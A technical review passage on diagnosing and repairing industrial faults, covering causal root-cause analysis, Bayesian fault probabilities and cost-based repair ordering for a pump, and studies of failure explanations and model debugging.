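Causal root-cause analysis starts from the abnormal reading itself instead of the model's output. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, developed Janzing and colleagues' approach into a method that asks whether the reading would still have been extreme if a certain part of the system had behaved normally. It works as follows:

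1. Engineers supply the causal graph.
2. Software uses data from normal operation to fit an equation for each quantity. The equation predicts the quantity from its direct causes and leaves a remainder, which the researchers call noise.
3. The software calculates how rare the abnormal reading is. Its outlier score is $S(x) = -\log P\{\tau(X) \ge \tau(x)\}$, where $\tau$ is any measure of how extreme a value is.
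4. It works out the remainder of each quantity in the current case.
5. It replaces these remainders with random values from normal operation, one after another, and records how much rarer the extreme reading becomes.
6. It averages the results over all possible orders, using Shapley's rule.

In step 5, the contribution of quantity $j$ is

$$C(j \mid I) = \log \frac{P_{I}}{P_{I \cup \{j\}}}$$

where $P_{I}$ is the probability of a reading at least this extreme once the software has replaced the remainders in the set $I$.

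The load and temperature example is small enough to calculate, counting only high temperatures as extreme. With the actual values in place, the temperature is certain to be 3 units above average, so the probability is 1. With a random load, it falls to 0.023. With the actual load and a random remainder for temperature, it is 0.159, and with both random it is 0.017. Natural logarithms give these contributions:

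| Order of replacement | Load | Temperature's own mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Load first | 3.78 | 0.29 |
| Temperature first | 2.24 | 1.84 |
| Average | 3.01 | 1.07 |

The averages add up to the outlier score of 4.08, and the load accounts for 74% of it. The technician should therefore find out why the pump's load is so high, even though temperature is the more unusual reading. If the load had been normal and the temperature just as high, the analysis would have attributed the outlier to the temperature's own mechanism.

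That mechanism covers everything between the load and the reading, including the bearing, the grease, the cooling and the sensor, so the method narrows the search to a stage in the process but doesn't identify the faulty part. A worn bearing would also affect the vibration, so the method might report two failed mechanisms. The technician would then have to recognise that they share a cause.

Newer methods try to account for unmeasured causes. In *Beyond Conditional Independence*, Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their method on a physical test rig with the true cause hidden from the software. The method identified the exact set of causes more often than any competing method.

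The loose temperature sensor needs separate treatment because it changes only the recorded value, whereas a bearing that is really hot also warms the parts around it. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) includes this difference in the causal model, so the result shows how an anomaly arose as well as where.

Step 2 still has a practical weakness. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method relies on its fitted equations in regions where there are hardly any data. For example, a plant may have years of records from a healthy pump but none from one vibrating at twice its normal level.

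### Accuracy on industrial systems

Recent tests of such methods have produced very different results. Muhammad and colleagues compared their own method with nine existing ones on three industrial test beds. In their method, software selects 15 candidate sensors and a language model ranks them. The table shows how often the top-ranked sensor or actuator was a true cause.

| Method | Water distribution (14 faults) | Water treatment (36) | Heating and ventilation (48) |
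|---|---|---|---|
| Best statistical method | 21.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Best method with a learned causal graph | 21.4% | 11.1% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.3% | 21.3% | 15.3% |
| Language model with a description of the system | 31.0% | 14.8% | 27.8% |

A technician relying on even the best of these results would go to the wrong place about two times out of three. With 14 faults, a single case changes the result by seven percentage points, so the language model's lead in the first column is uncertain. The methods did much better on web applications made up of many small programs, where the best statistical method was right in 56% to 86% of cases. In these applications, the faulty program's own readings usually rise far above normal.

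Learning the graph from more data did not help. The water treatment plant's graph, learned from several days of normal operation, contained the true cause in 86.1% of cases, but no graph method ranked it first in more than 8.3%. Muhammad and colleagues recommend a short list of possible causes, with the evidence for each, instead of a single answer.

*MATERO-RCA* (Tao, Huang and Xiao, 2026) reports far higher figures for a computer-controlled lathe, using 100 labelled fault events and a causal graph drawn by experts. The paper's own method ranked a true cause first every time. CIRCA, the best graph method on the water systems, did so in 78.3% of cases.

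The expert graph probably explains only part of the gap. BARO, a statistical method that ranks sensors by how much they have changed and needs no graph, reached 87.2% on the lathe but at most 21.4% on the three test beds. The lathe's faults may therefore be easier to locate, and a plant can't assume that its pumps resemble either benchmark.

All of these percentages measure how often a method names the right signal, such as a valve position or a sensor reading. A technician who gets the right signal still has to decide which part is faulty.

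#### Where the causal graph comes from

Software can propose a graph from data, but different algorithms may draw different ones. *CausalTrace* (2025) describes applying two algorithms to the same eight variables from a prototype assembly line. One drew 20 arrows and the other 15. *PyRCA* (2023), which presents a software library for root-cause analysis, acknowledges that learned graphs are often inaccurate. The library lets users require or forbid particular arrows. For instance, an engineer could forbid an arrow from bearing temperature to hall temperature.

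Confirmed repairs are another source. *EvoCause* (2026) revises the graph to match past incidents in which experts marked the root-cause alarms. This would work best at a plant where technicians record what they found as well as which alarm they answered.

Choosing sensors by their attribution scores is riskier. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) proposes selecting inputs with SHAP and then running causal algorithms on them. This keeps the causal graph small, but if the selected sensors show only symptoms, the graph can't contain the cause.

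Budhathoki and colleagues tested their method on incomplete graphs. They generated 1,000 random systems, removed 10%, 20% or 40% of the arrows, and compared the method with a ranking by deviation. The method became less accurate as they removed more arrows, but it was never less accurate than ranking by deviation. That is mildly reassuring, though the systems were linear and the researchers only removed arrows. They warn against generalising the result, since there is no reason to expect the method to work if the equations are badly wrong.

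Feedback causes a further problem, because the graph in this method can't contain loops. The pump's controller changes the speed in response to the flow, and the speed changes the flow. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows that with linear equations and a strong enough disturbance, software can produce a short list of possible root causes without knowing the graph, even if it contains loops. The list may also include a direct cause of the faulty quantity if both are in the same loop.

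### From readings to faults with Bayes' rule

A technician who hears that both readings are high will think of several faults and consider some more likely than others. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. It combines how common each fault is with how well it explains the readings:

$$P(F_k \mid E) = \frac{P(F_k)\,P(E \mid F_k)}{\sum_j P(F_j)\,P(E \mid F_j)}$$

$F_k$ is one possible fault and $E$ is the evidence, here high vibration and high temperature. $P(F_k)$ is the prior, the probability of the fault before anyone looks at the readings. $P(E \mid F_k)$ is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these readings if that fault is present. The sum covers all the faults being considered.

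Suppose half of the pump's past alarms came from a loose temperature sensor, 30% from a clogged intake filter and 20% from a worn bearing. A worn bearing usually raises both the temperature and vibration readings. A clogged filter can starve the pump of water and make it vibrate and run hot, but often doesn't. A loose sensor affects only the temperature reading, so a high vibration reading would need another cause.

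| Possible fault | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Clogged filter | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Loose sensor | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The bearing has gone from the least likely fault to the most likely. Unlike an attribution score, the filter's 0.3 is the probability that the filter is the cause. Which repair to try first also depends on costs.

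The calculation can continue as evidence comes in. Suppose the technician holds a thermometer against the housing and confirms that it is hot. If the chance of finding it hot is 0.9 with either a worn bearing or a clogged filter and 0.1 with a loose sensor, the probabilities become 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03. This measurement almost rules out a loose sensor but doesn't help the technician choose between the other two faults.

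#### When the probabilities are wrong

The priors can come from maintenance records, if these are reliable. An entry such as "replaced bearing" records what somebody did, but the old bearing may have been fine. Better evidence comes from records of what technicians found and whether the alarm came back. Many pumps also have too few recorded faults for precise figures. If two of ten past alarms came from worn bearings, the prior is 0.2, but one fewer or one more would change it to 0.1 or 0.3.

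Small changes in the priors can change which fault ranks first. If the priors were 0.1 for the bearing, 0.3 for the filter and 0.6 for the sensor, the same readings would give probabilities of 0.32, 0.38 and 0.30. The filter would now lead, but the three would be so close that the order would mean little. If the screen showed only the most likely fault, the operator would not see how close the others were.

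A plant can get the likelihoods from its engineers or from a failure mode and effects analysis, a table that lists the ways equipment or a process can fail, with their causes and effects. Such tables may not transfer well from one production line to another. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) describes a method that used the tables of several lines to explain why a machine had failed to grip a chip. The method's top suggestion was poor electrical grounding, which had nothing to do with that machine's line.

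Counting the same evidence twice makes a diagnosis look more certain than it is. Suppose the pump has a second pair of sensors right beside the first, and the software treats their matching readings as new evidence with the same likelihoods. The probability of a worn bearing rises from 0.50 to 0.77, although the extra readings add no information about the bearing. The second pair would help expose a loose sensor, but only if the likelihoods accounted for the fact that the two pairs normally agree.

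Bayes' rule also can't identify a fault that isn't on the list. If the real problem is a misaligned coupling, the calculation still divides all the probability among the bearing, the filter and the sensor. Adding a row for other faults, with a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.5, and scaling the existing priors down to sum to 0.9, lowers the bearing's probability to 0.42 and gives the new row 0.16. The 0.5 is a guess, but leaving out the row means assuming that no other fault is possible.

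## Turning a diagnosed fault into a repair step

The Bayesian calculation for the pump gave final probabilities of 50% for a worn bearing, 30% for a clogged intake filter and 20% for a loose temperature sensor. To act on this diagnosis, a technician needs to know which repair to try first and needs a repair step, which is a specific action that a person can carry out and check.

The table shows what a plant would have to add to the diagnosis "clogged filter". The details are invented but typical of a pump job.

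| What to add | Example for the clogged filter | Where a plant might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Component and location | Intake filter, on the suction side of the pump | Plant drawings, equipment list |
| Confirming test | Compare the pressure before and after the filter | Failure-mode table, manual |
| Procedure | Open the housing, clean or replace the element, close and refill | Manual |
| Parts and tools | Filter element, housing seal, two wrenches | Manual, past work orders |
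| Safety conditions | Power locked off, valves closed, pressure released | Site safety rules, manual |
| Cost | One hour of work and the price of an element | Past work orders |
| Sign that it worked | The pressure drop and the vibration return to normal at the usual load | Failure-mode table, past work orders |

The confirming test keeps the technician from replacing a working part, and the last row lets them notice if they repaired the wrong thing. The safety conditions matter more when software is involved, because a control system may remotely start a pump while someone has a hand in it.

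### Tables, manuals and work orders

Many plants already have most of this information, but in different places. If engineers add a test and a remedy to each row of a failure mode and effects analysis, software can look up the repair once someone has diagnosed the fault. The manual has the procedure, part numbers and clearances, but it describes the pump as delivered and may not cover a seal that the plant changed later. Past work orders show how long the job took on this pump and which parts the technician used. The recorded hours may overstate the work, since four hours on a filter job may include three spent waiting for the filter.

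Developers of rule-based troubleshooting systems in the 1980s wrote repair instructions into the software. General Electric's DELTA, for example, guided mechanics through diagnosing a diesel-electric locomotive and then told them how to repair the fault. This approach keeps each fault and its remedy together, but people have to write every rule and update it when the equipment changes. A rule that links one fault to one repair also doesn't help a technician who has only an afternoon to deal with three possible faults.

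In *Decision-Theoretic Case-Based Reasoning*, Breese and Heckerman (1994) proposed storing diagnostic cases in a network that links symptoms to causes and gives each link a strength. A plant could build a similar network from work orders that record what technicians found.

### Which repair to try first

Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994), in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, treat the choice of repair as a problem of cost. Their article *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1995) notes that the main aim is usually to repair the device, not just to diagnose it. Under certain assumptions, the average cost is lowest when the technician divides each fault's probability by the cost of its repair and starts with the highest result. Cost can mean hours, money or a combination. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Bayesian-Network Troubleshooters*, which deals with printers, counts both the time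 an action takes and the price of anything the person has to buy.

Suppose that replacing the pump's bearing takes eight hours, cleaning the filter takes one, and refitting the sensor takes a quarter of an hour.

| Fault | Probability | Repair time (hours) | Probability ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sensor | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Clogged filter | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Worn bearing | 0.5 | 8 | 0.06 |

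The technician should therefore refit the sensor, then clean the filter, and replace the bearing only if the trouble continues. The expected cost of repair is

$$\text{ECR} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(1-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}p_j\Bigr)\,C_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the fault that repair $i$ would fix and $C_i$ is the cost of that repair. The bracket is the chance that none of the earlier repairs has worked, so that the technician has to go on to repair $i$. For the pump this gives

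$$0.25 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 8 = 5.05 \text{ hours.}$$

A technician who went by probability alone would start with the bearing:

$$8 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 8.55 \text{ hours.}$$

That is the slowest of the six possible orders. If the technician knew the fault from the start, the average would be 4.35 hours. A perfect diagnosis would therefore save only 42 minutes over the best order, while a bad order wastes three and a half hours. For this pump, adding repair times to the screen would probably help more than improving the model.

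Comparing two consecutive repairs shows why each fault's probability is divided by its repair time. Cleaning the filter before replacing the bearing saves eight hours of bearing work whenever the filter is the fault, an average saving of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 hours. Replacing the bearing first saves one hour of filter work whenever the bearing is the fault, an average saving of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 hours. The filter should therefore come first, and the same comparison works for any two consecutive repairs.

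#### What the rule assumes

The order is the cheapest on average only if all of these hold:

- Exactly one of the listed faults is present, and repairing it solves the problem.
- The cost of a repair doesn't depend on what the technician has already done.
- Between repairs, the technician only checks whether the machine works, and this check is free.

A pump can easily violate all three assumptions. A clogged filter can damage the bearing, so both faults may be present. If both repairs require draining the pump, doing them together takes less time than the sum of their separate times, because the technician drains it only once.

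The assumption that checking a repair takes no time suits a printer, where someone prints a page and looks at it. A pump may have to run for a while before anyone can tell whether the repair worked. If every repair needed a two-hour test run, the filter would move ahead of the sensor (0.3 ÷ 3 against 0.2 ÷ 2.25). The order changes once the test run exceeds 75 minutes, because the sensor's quick refit is then no longer enough to keep it ahead. A test run also puts the pump at risk if the bearing really is worn. Repair hours don't include that risk, so a plant would have to add the expected damage to the cost.

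#### When to inspect, measure or replace the whole pump

Technicians can inspect many parts before replacing them. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: A Framework for Repair and Experiment*, Breese and Heckerman (1996) show that for such parts the inspection cost replaces the repair cost in the ratio. Suppose a half-hour test reliably shows whether the bearing is worn. The bearing's ratio rises from 0.06 to 1, so the technician should now test it first, although it is still the slowest part to replace. The average falls from 5.05 to about 4.9 hours. The gain is small because in half of cases the test only confirms that the eight-hour job is necessary.

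Other measurements give information about several faults at once, such as holding a thermometer against the bearing housing. Heckerman and colleagues' method is to work out the best plan for each possible result, average the costs and add the cost of measuring:

$$\text{ECO} = C_o + \sum_k P(o=k)\,\text{ECR}_k$$

Here $C_o$ is the cost of the measurement, $P(o=k)$ is the probability of result $k$, and $\text{ECR}_k$ is the expected cost of repair after that result. The measurement is worth making if the total is lower than the expected cost without it.

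The chance of finding a hot housing is again 0.9 with a worn bearing or a clogged filter and 0.1 with a loose sensor. If the housing is hot, the technician should start with the filter, and the repair takes 6.0 hours on average. If it is cool, they should start with the sensor, and the repair takes 2.1 hours on average. The probability of a hot housing is 0.74, so the overall average is 5.00 hours. Using the thermometer saves just under three minutes, so it isn't worth fetching from the other end of the plant. The temperature is good evidence about whether the sensor is loose, but refitting the sensor takes only 15 minutes anyway.

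Heckerman and colleagues also include a "service call", an expensive option that is certain to work. In their example, an aircraft mechanic on the runway stops looking for the fault and replaces the whole engine. Suppose that swapping the entire pump, including its sensors, takes four hours. The technician should still try the sensor and the filter first, but if neither fixes the fault, swapping the pump is quicker than eight hours of bearing work. The average time falls to 3.05 hours, not counting any later work on the old pump in the workshop.

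Changing the setup can also be a test. Breese and Heckerman give the example of a person who can't print over a network and tries a local printer. A technician could swap the pump's temperature sensor with an identical one from the standby pump. If the high reading moves with the sensor, the sensor is at fault.

Software that updates the plan after each step has to discard observations that a repair may have made out of date. Once the technician has refitted the loose sensor, for example, the software can't use the old temperature reading to judge the pump's current condition. Heckerman and colleagues remove such readings before they recalculate.

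The method looks only one measurement ahead, because working out every possible plan soon becomes impractical. With five components and three possible measurements, the decision tree already has nearly 340,000 endpoints. The method was applied to printing problems, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines, and the plans were reported to be of high quality. A spreadsheet could handle the arithmetic for a short list of pump faults, but reliable probabilities and repair times are harder to get.

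### Do explanations help people choose the remedy?

A correct order of repairs is useful only if people understand what they are supposed to fix. The most direct evidence comes from *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), a study of a simulated robot that failed to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The failures had six causes: the object was missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects, or the robot was lost or had a motor problem. Each cause had one remedy, so the researchers' diagram of causes and remedies is a very small failure-mode table.

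They recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had made no mistakes in the opening round, since the study was meant for non-experts. The remaining 70 named the cause and a solution for six failures shown without any explanation, then did the same for 12 more shown with one of five kinds of explanation. The last column of the table adds a possible equivalent for the pump.

| Explanation | Robot that can't find a hidden object | Possible equivalent at the pump |
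|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Failed action | It could not find the object | The pump isn't reaching its normal flow |
| Failed action and cause | It could not find the object because something hides it | The pump isn't reaching its normal flow because the filter is clogged |
| Last success and failed action | It finished scanning but could not find the object | The pump reached full speed but not its normal flow |
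| Last success, failed action and cause | It finished scanning but could not find the object because something hides it | The pump reached full speed but not its normal flow, because the filter is clogged |

Das and colleagues measured how much each person's F1 score rose between the two rounds. The F1 score combines how often someone is right when they name a cause with how many of that cause's cases they recognise.

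People who learned the cause improved more at identifying failures than people who had no explanation (p = 0.001) or an explanation without the cause (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing solutions than people with no explanation (p = 0.007). Mentioning the last successful action also helped with both tasks compared with no explanation (p = 0.003 and p = 0.006). The version with all the information had the highest scores. It was especially useful when the robot was lost or had a motor problem, problems that nobody could see in the pictures, just as nobody can see a worn bearing inside its housing.

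People unsurprisingly identify a cause better after reading what it is, but whether this helps them choose a solution is less certain. When the researchers compared all the groups together, including the cause had an effect on solutions that fell just short of significance, and the paper reports no significant advantage over explanations that named only the failed action. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), did find such an advantage, with 45 participants. Together, the two studies make it likely that knowing the cause helps people choose a solution, at least when each cause has only one solution.

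#### Explanations from a neural network

The researchers had written these explanations by hand, knowing the true cause. They then used 60 simulated failures in the kitchen to train a neural network to write the fullest version, word by word, from data such as the robot's speed, its distance from the object and the status of each action. On 12 failures in an office with different objects, the network's explanations were exactly right 82% of the time, averaged over ten training runs.

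In a second study, 41 people practised on kitchen failures and then judged the 12 office failures with handwritten explanations, generated ones or none. Both kinds of explanation clearly helped people identify causes. When identifying solutions, people did significantly better with handwritten explanations than with none (p = 0.038), but the improvement with generated ones was not quite significant (p = 0.060). Das and colleagues call the two kinds equally effective, but groups of only 12 to 15 people could have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

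The researchers had also chosen the best of ten networks by its performance on the same office failures they showed to participants, so an ordinary network would probably have done worse. Some of the wrong explanations gave a completely different type of cause, such as an object out of reach when the motor control had failed. At the pump, a mistake like that would send a technician to clean the filter when the bearing was worn.

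None of the participants repaired anything. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (Khanna, Yadollahi et al., 2023) describes the design of an experiment that comes closer to a real repair, but reports no results. A robot stocking a shelf explains that an object is too heavy for its arm and asks the person to put it on the shelf. The researchers planned to test whether such explanations can become shorter when the same failure happens again. Shorter explanations would suit a technician who has cleaned the same filter five times.

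### When the system carries out the repair itself

An automated system could also respond to a fault on its own, for example by slowing the pump down. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) surveyed 162 people online about household robots that changed their plan when they could not carry out a request. In one story, a robot puts the groceries on the kitchen table because another household member has told it to keep off the counter. Each participant judged four versions of one story.

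| What the robot did | Responses calling the action appropriate | Responses calling the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Changed the plan and named the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Changed the plan and explained the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Changed the plan and explained the conflict and its choice | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that repairs with explanations increase trust and satisfaction. But the robot did the same thing in the last three versions, and the share of people who found its action appropriate rose from 47.5% to 76.5%. A good explanation made the same action look better, which is welcome if the action was sensible but could also win approval for a bad repair. The online study had no version in which the robot changed the plan without explaining, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit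 came from the repair.

People were less forgiving when the new plan was risky, as when a robot that could not walk the dogs let them out the back door instead. Twenty-four people then talked to a physical robot about situations involving safety, privacy or extra work, eight for each. Seven of the eight in the safety group considered the risks severe, and five thought the robot should stop and tell someone rather than attempt a repair by itself. People in the extra-work group accepted imperfect repairs if a mistake would be easy to correct.

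A plant could apply the same distinction to the pump. Software might slow the pump on its own if the process can tolerate less flow, and ask the operator before doing anything that could endanger people or stop production. This suggestion extrapolates from homes to factories, and the study measured opinions about imagined or staged events, not whether the repairs worked.

### A recommendation to replace a cutting tool

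The system in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, from November 2026, gets closer to a repair step than most explanation tools. It monitors the cutter of a computer-controlled milling machine, which wears down and eventually spoils the workpiece. A neural network uses ten vibration measures from the last seven cutting passes to classify the wear as incipient, normal or severe. Other software then collects the evidence in a fixed record:

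- the predicted wear and the network's confidence in it;
- the five inputs that affected the prediction most, and whether each supported it;
- how those inputs changed over the seven passes;
- the prediction of a second, independent model;
- a warning flag if confidence is below 0.85 or the two models disagree.

The software finds the influential inputs by setting each input to its average and measuring how much the network's score changes. This is simpler than SHAP and always gives the same result for the same data.

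A fixed rule turns the record into one of three actions. If the flag is set, someone should check the tool. If there is no flag and the wear is severe, someone should replace the tool. Otherwise, the machine can keep running. A language model writes the report but can't change the action. This division of work is sensible because it keeps the operator from skipping a check just because the report reads well.

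In one case, the network correctly predicted incipient wear, but with a confidence of only 0.55, and three of the five main inputs counted against the prediction. The report recommended measuring the wear on the tool, which is the kind of confirming test a pump technician needs.

#### How well it worked

The researchers tested the classifier on recordings from three cutters. It reached an average F1 score of 98% across the three kinds of wear, but the training data included passes next to the test passes, from the same cutters and with almost identical wear. When they trained it on two cutters and tested it on the third, the score fell to 56%. Workshops fit new cutters all the time, so the lower score is more realistic. That score rose to 92% with more sensors and redefined classes, but the new classes were based on the number of passes, not measured wear.

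The flag did well on familiar cutters. Of 920 predictions, ten were wrong, and the flag caught nine of them while prompting 31 unnecessary checks. On a second set of 146 recordings from another machine, it caught 24 of 25 errors with 21 unnecessary checks. These results are encouraging for such a simple mechanism. The paper gives no such figures for the test on unfamiliar cutters, where the classifier was wrong far more often and the flag would have been most useful.

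Three engineers with over ten years of machining experience each rated reports on 100 cases without knowing who or what had written them. The reports came from the language model and two fixed templates. The basic template listed the evidence item by item. The improved one grouped the inputs by their effect, summarised the trends and matched the urgency of the wording to the action. The table shows the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

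| | Basic template | Improved template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows what to do next | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in deciding on a replacement | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |

The language model did better than both templates on every question, but the improved template achieved 59% to 77% of the language model's gain over the basic template. Most of the benefit therefore came from arranging the evidence well. The gap between the language model and the improved template was smallest on what to do next, because both gave the same prescribed action. A plant that doesn't want to use a language model could get most of the benefit from a few well-written rules, which would take a fraction of a second instead of the language model's ten seconds.

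The numbers and the prescribed action in the generated reports matched the record in 550 of 552 cases, and the checking software couldn't read the other two. The ratings don't show whether the reports led to better decisions, because the engineers never had to decide whether to replace a tool. Nobody has tried the system in a working machine shop.

The explanations also have a weakness that a template or a language model can't fix. In the case with 0.55 confidence, the most influential input was the average vibration along one axis. The researchers note that this average mainly reflects the sensor's offset and slow drift, and that the network may use it as a measure of elapsed time. An operator who read that it was rising or falling would learn almost nothing about the tool.

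The cutter is also an easy case because it is a single part with a single remedy, and every machinist knows how to change it. The report therefore doesn't need to give a location, a list of parts or a procedure. For the pump, the software would have to choose among several repairs and then supply all three.

### Instructions for each role

Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, argue that no formal framework yet exists for turning model outputs into instructions that fit a person's role and situation. Industry 5.0 is a European term for manufacturing that puts workers' needs, sustainability and resilience alongside efficiency. Their example replaces "variable X1 drives fatigue" with "lower the bench 85 cm to reduce overhead reaching". The example shows how hard this is, because a worker can't tell whether to lower the bench to a height of 85 centimetres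 or by 85 centimetres, which would be impractical for most benches.

The survey by Pereira and colleagues is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Its 39 core papers are about monitoring workers' fatigue and mental load and adapting schedules to them, not about repairing machines. The search required terms from both topics, so it would have missed most work on fault diagnosis, and the survey leaves out companies' own systems. To support the claim, Pereira and colleagues cite a 2024 European Commission roadmap that lists explanations for interactive support among the technologies that still need development. The roadmap is evidence of a need, but it doesn't establish that nobody has met it.

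If the claim means that no formal method leads from a diagnosis to an action, it is wrong. Heckerman and colleagues had one in 1994, and the tool-wear system has a simple one. The part about roles holds up better. Both methods produce one plan for one reader, whereas the pump needs at least three messages:

| Role | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Operator | Switch to the standby pump and leave this one off until the technician releases it. |
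| Technician | Refit the temperature sensor (15 minutes). If the trouble continues, clean the intake filter (one hour). |
| Maintenance planner | Reserve a bearing and eight hours of work. The chance of needing them is 50%. |

All three follow from the same probabilities and repair times, so software could fill them in from one record. It would also have to keep them consistent, so that if the technician finds that the sensor was loose and the alarm clears, the planner can release the bearing and the operator can use the pump again.

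## Correcting the model when the decision was wrong

Suppose the technician tests the pump's bearing, inspects the intake filter and finds both in good order. The alarm was a model error. Someone has to find out why the model was wrong, but the technician can do only part of that work.

| Source of the error | Example at the pump | What a technician can check | What only a developer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
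| Drifting sensor | The temperature reading creeps up by a degree a month | The reading against a calibrated thermometer | Remove the false readings from the training data |
| Changed operating conditions | The pump now handles warmer water | What changed in the plant, and when | Retrain the model with data from the new conditions |
| Wrong training label | A record lists a worn bearing, but the old bearing was sound | Old work orders and any parts the workshop kept | Correct the label and retrain |
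| Misleading pattern | The model treats a warm pump hall as a sign of wear | Whether a high-ranking input could plausibly be related to the fault | Stop the model from relying on the pattern |

A technician can recalibrate or replace a drifting sensor without a developer's help. But the false readings stay in the plant's records, and the model may learn from them the next time someone retrains it.

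Changed conditions may be the most common source of wrong decisions. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes TAMIS, a system that checks production data for the French electricity company EDF. Most of its false alarms came from data unlike its training data. When the researchers tested it on thermal power data it had not seen in training, its accuracy score fell by about 34%, though the exact figure is uncertain because the thermal data contained only 12 labelled anomalies. For camera inspection, *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) lists new component variants, different lighting and recalibrated cameras as typical changes.

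A labelling error can be as simple as a defective part among the examples of good ones. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on photographs of manufactured parts and found signs that the quality of the images meant to show faultless parts affected how well the models worked in use.

A misleading pattern is harder to notice because the model may do well in tests. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis* (2020) reports an experiment with pairs of bearing recordings that had the same type of fault and the same operating conditions. The models told the two recordings apart with high accuracy, although nothing about the fault should have let them do so. They had learned to recognise where a recording came from. If a plant's faulty examples all come from one pump, its model could learn to recognise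 that pump instead of the fault.

### Switching off part of a model

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a misleading pattern can turn off the part that responds to it and see whether the output changes. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool for doing this with CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Because a single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, the tool uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the model's internal signals into components that are easier to name, such as "woman" or "text in the image".

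The work has four steps:

1. The model classifies an image.
2. The tool ranks the components by their attribution scores and shows example images that activate each one.
3. The user forms a hypothesis about which component caused the error.
4. The user turns that component up or down and runs the model again.

In the last step, the tool rescales the component:

$$a_j' = a_j(1 + m_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of component $j$, meaning how strongly it responds to the image, and $m_j$ is the position of a slider between −1 and 1. In one example, the model answers "nurse" instead of "doctor", and the component for "woman" has an activation of 3.3. Moving the slider to −1 reduces the activation to 0, which switches the component off. A slider position of 0 leaves the activation at 3.3, and a position of 1 doubles it to 6.6. If the model is run again with the component off and the answer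 changes to "doctor", the component contributed to the error. This second run measures the contribution, which the attribution score only estimates.

Labarta and colleagues tried the tool with eight machine learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used this technique. Each was asked to correct two failures. In one, words written over an image misled the model. In the other, the model assigned women to lower-status jobs than men. Participants first worked with the attributions alone and then received the sliders.

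All eight participants corrected both failures, averaging 2.1 attempts for the written words and 1.5 for the gender bias. Afterwards, six based their trust in the explanations on how the model had responded to their changes, which is a better reason for trust than a plausible ranking.

The perfect success rate is less impressive because the tool showed the correct answer beside each image, so participants knew when to stop. One participant corrected the first failure on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or the component responsible, so a corrected output does not prove that the user has found the cause. Both failures were also easy to see in the images, and Labarta and colleagues warn against expecting similar success with subtler ones.

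Three participants also worried that changing one component might disturb others. Three pointed out that correcting one image doesn't show that the same change will work on the next. At the pump, switching off a component that responds to high temperatures might stop the false alarms in summer, but the model might then miss a bearing that really was overheating. One participant suggested a score for how much a local correction worsens the model's performance elsewhere, which would address both concerns.

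For now, this is a tool for developers. No operators or technicians took part. Even among the specialists who did, only one understood that the slider multiplied the activation, and some doubted that models outside image recognition would have components people could name.

### Patterns that nobody suspects

The participants could guess what had gone wrong by looking at the images, but in a plant the developer may not know which pattern to look for.

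Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture. Attribution heatmaps highlighted the background, but when 54 people rated models for a company that sold animal classifiers, they were unsure about the model that relied on backgrounds and did not clearly reject it.

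People rejected models with wrong training labels or damaged internal settings mainly because they could see that the models' answers were wrong. The heatmaps did little to reveal wrong labels, because an image's heatmap looked similar whether its training label had been right or wrong. Operators can't spot a false pump alarm on the screen the way people can spot a wrong dog breed.

A later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on a misleading pattern. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three explanations. The table shows the median rating on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

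| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
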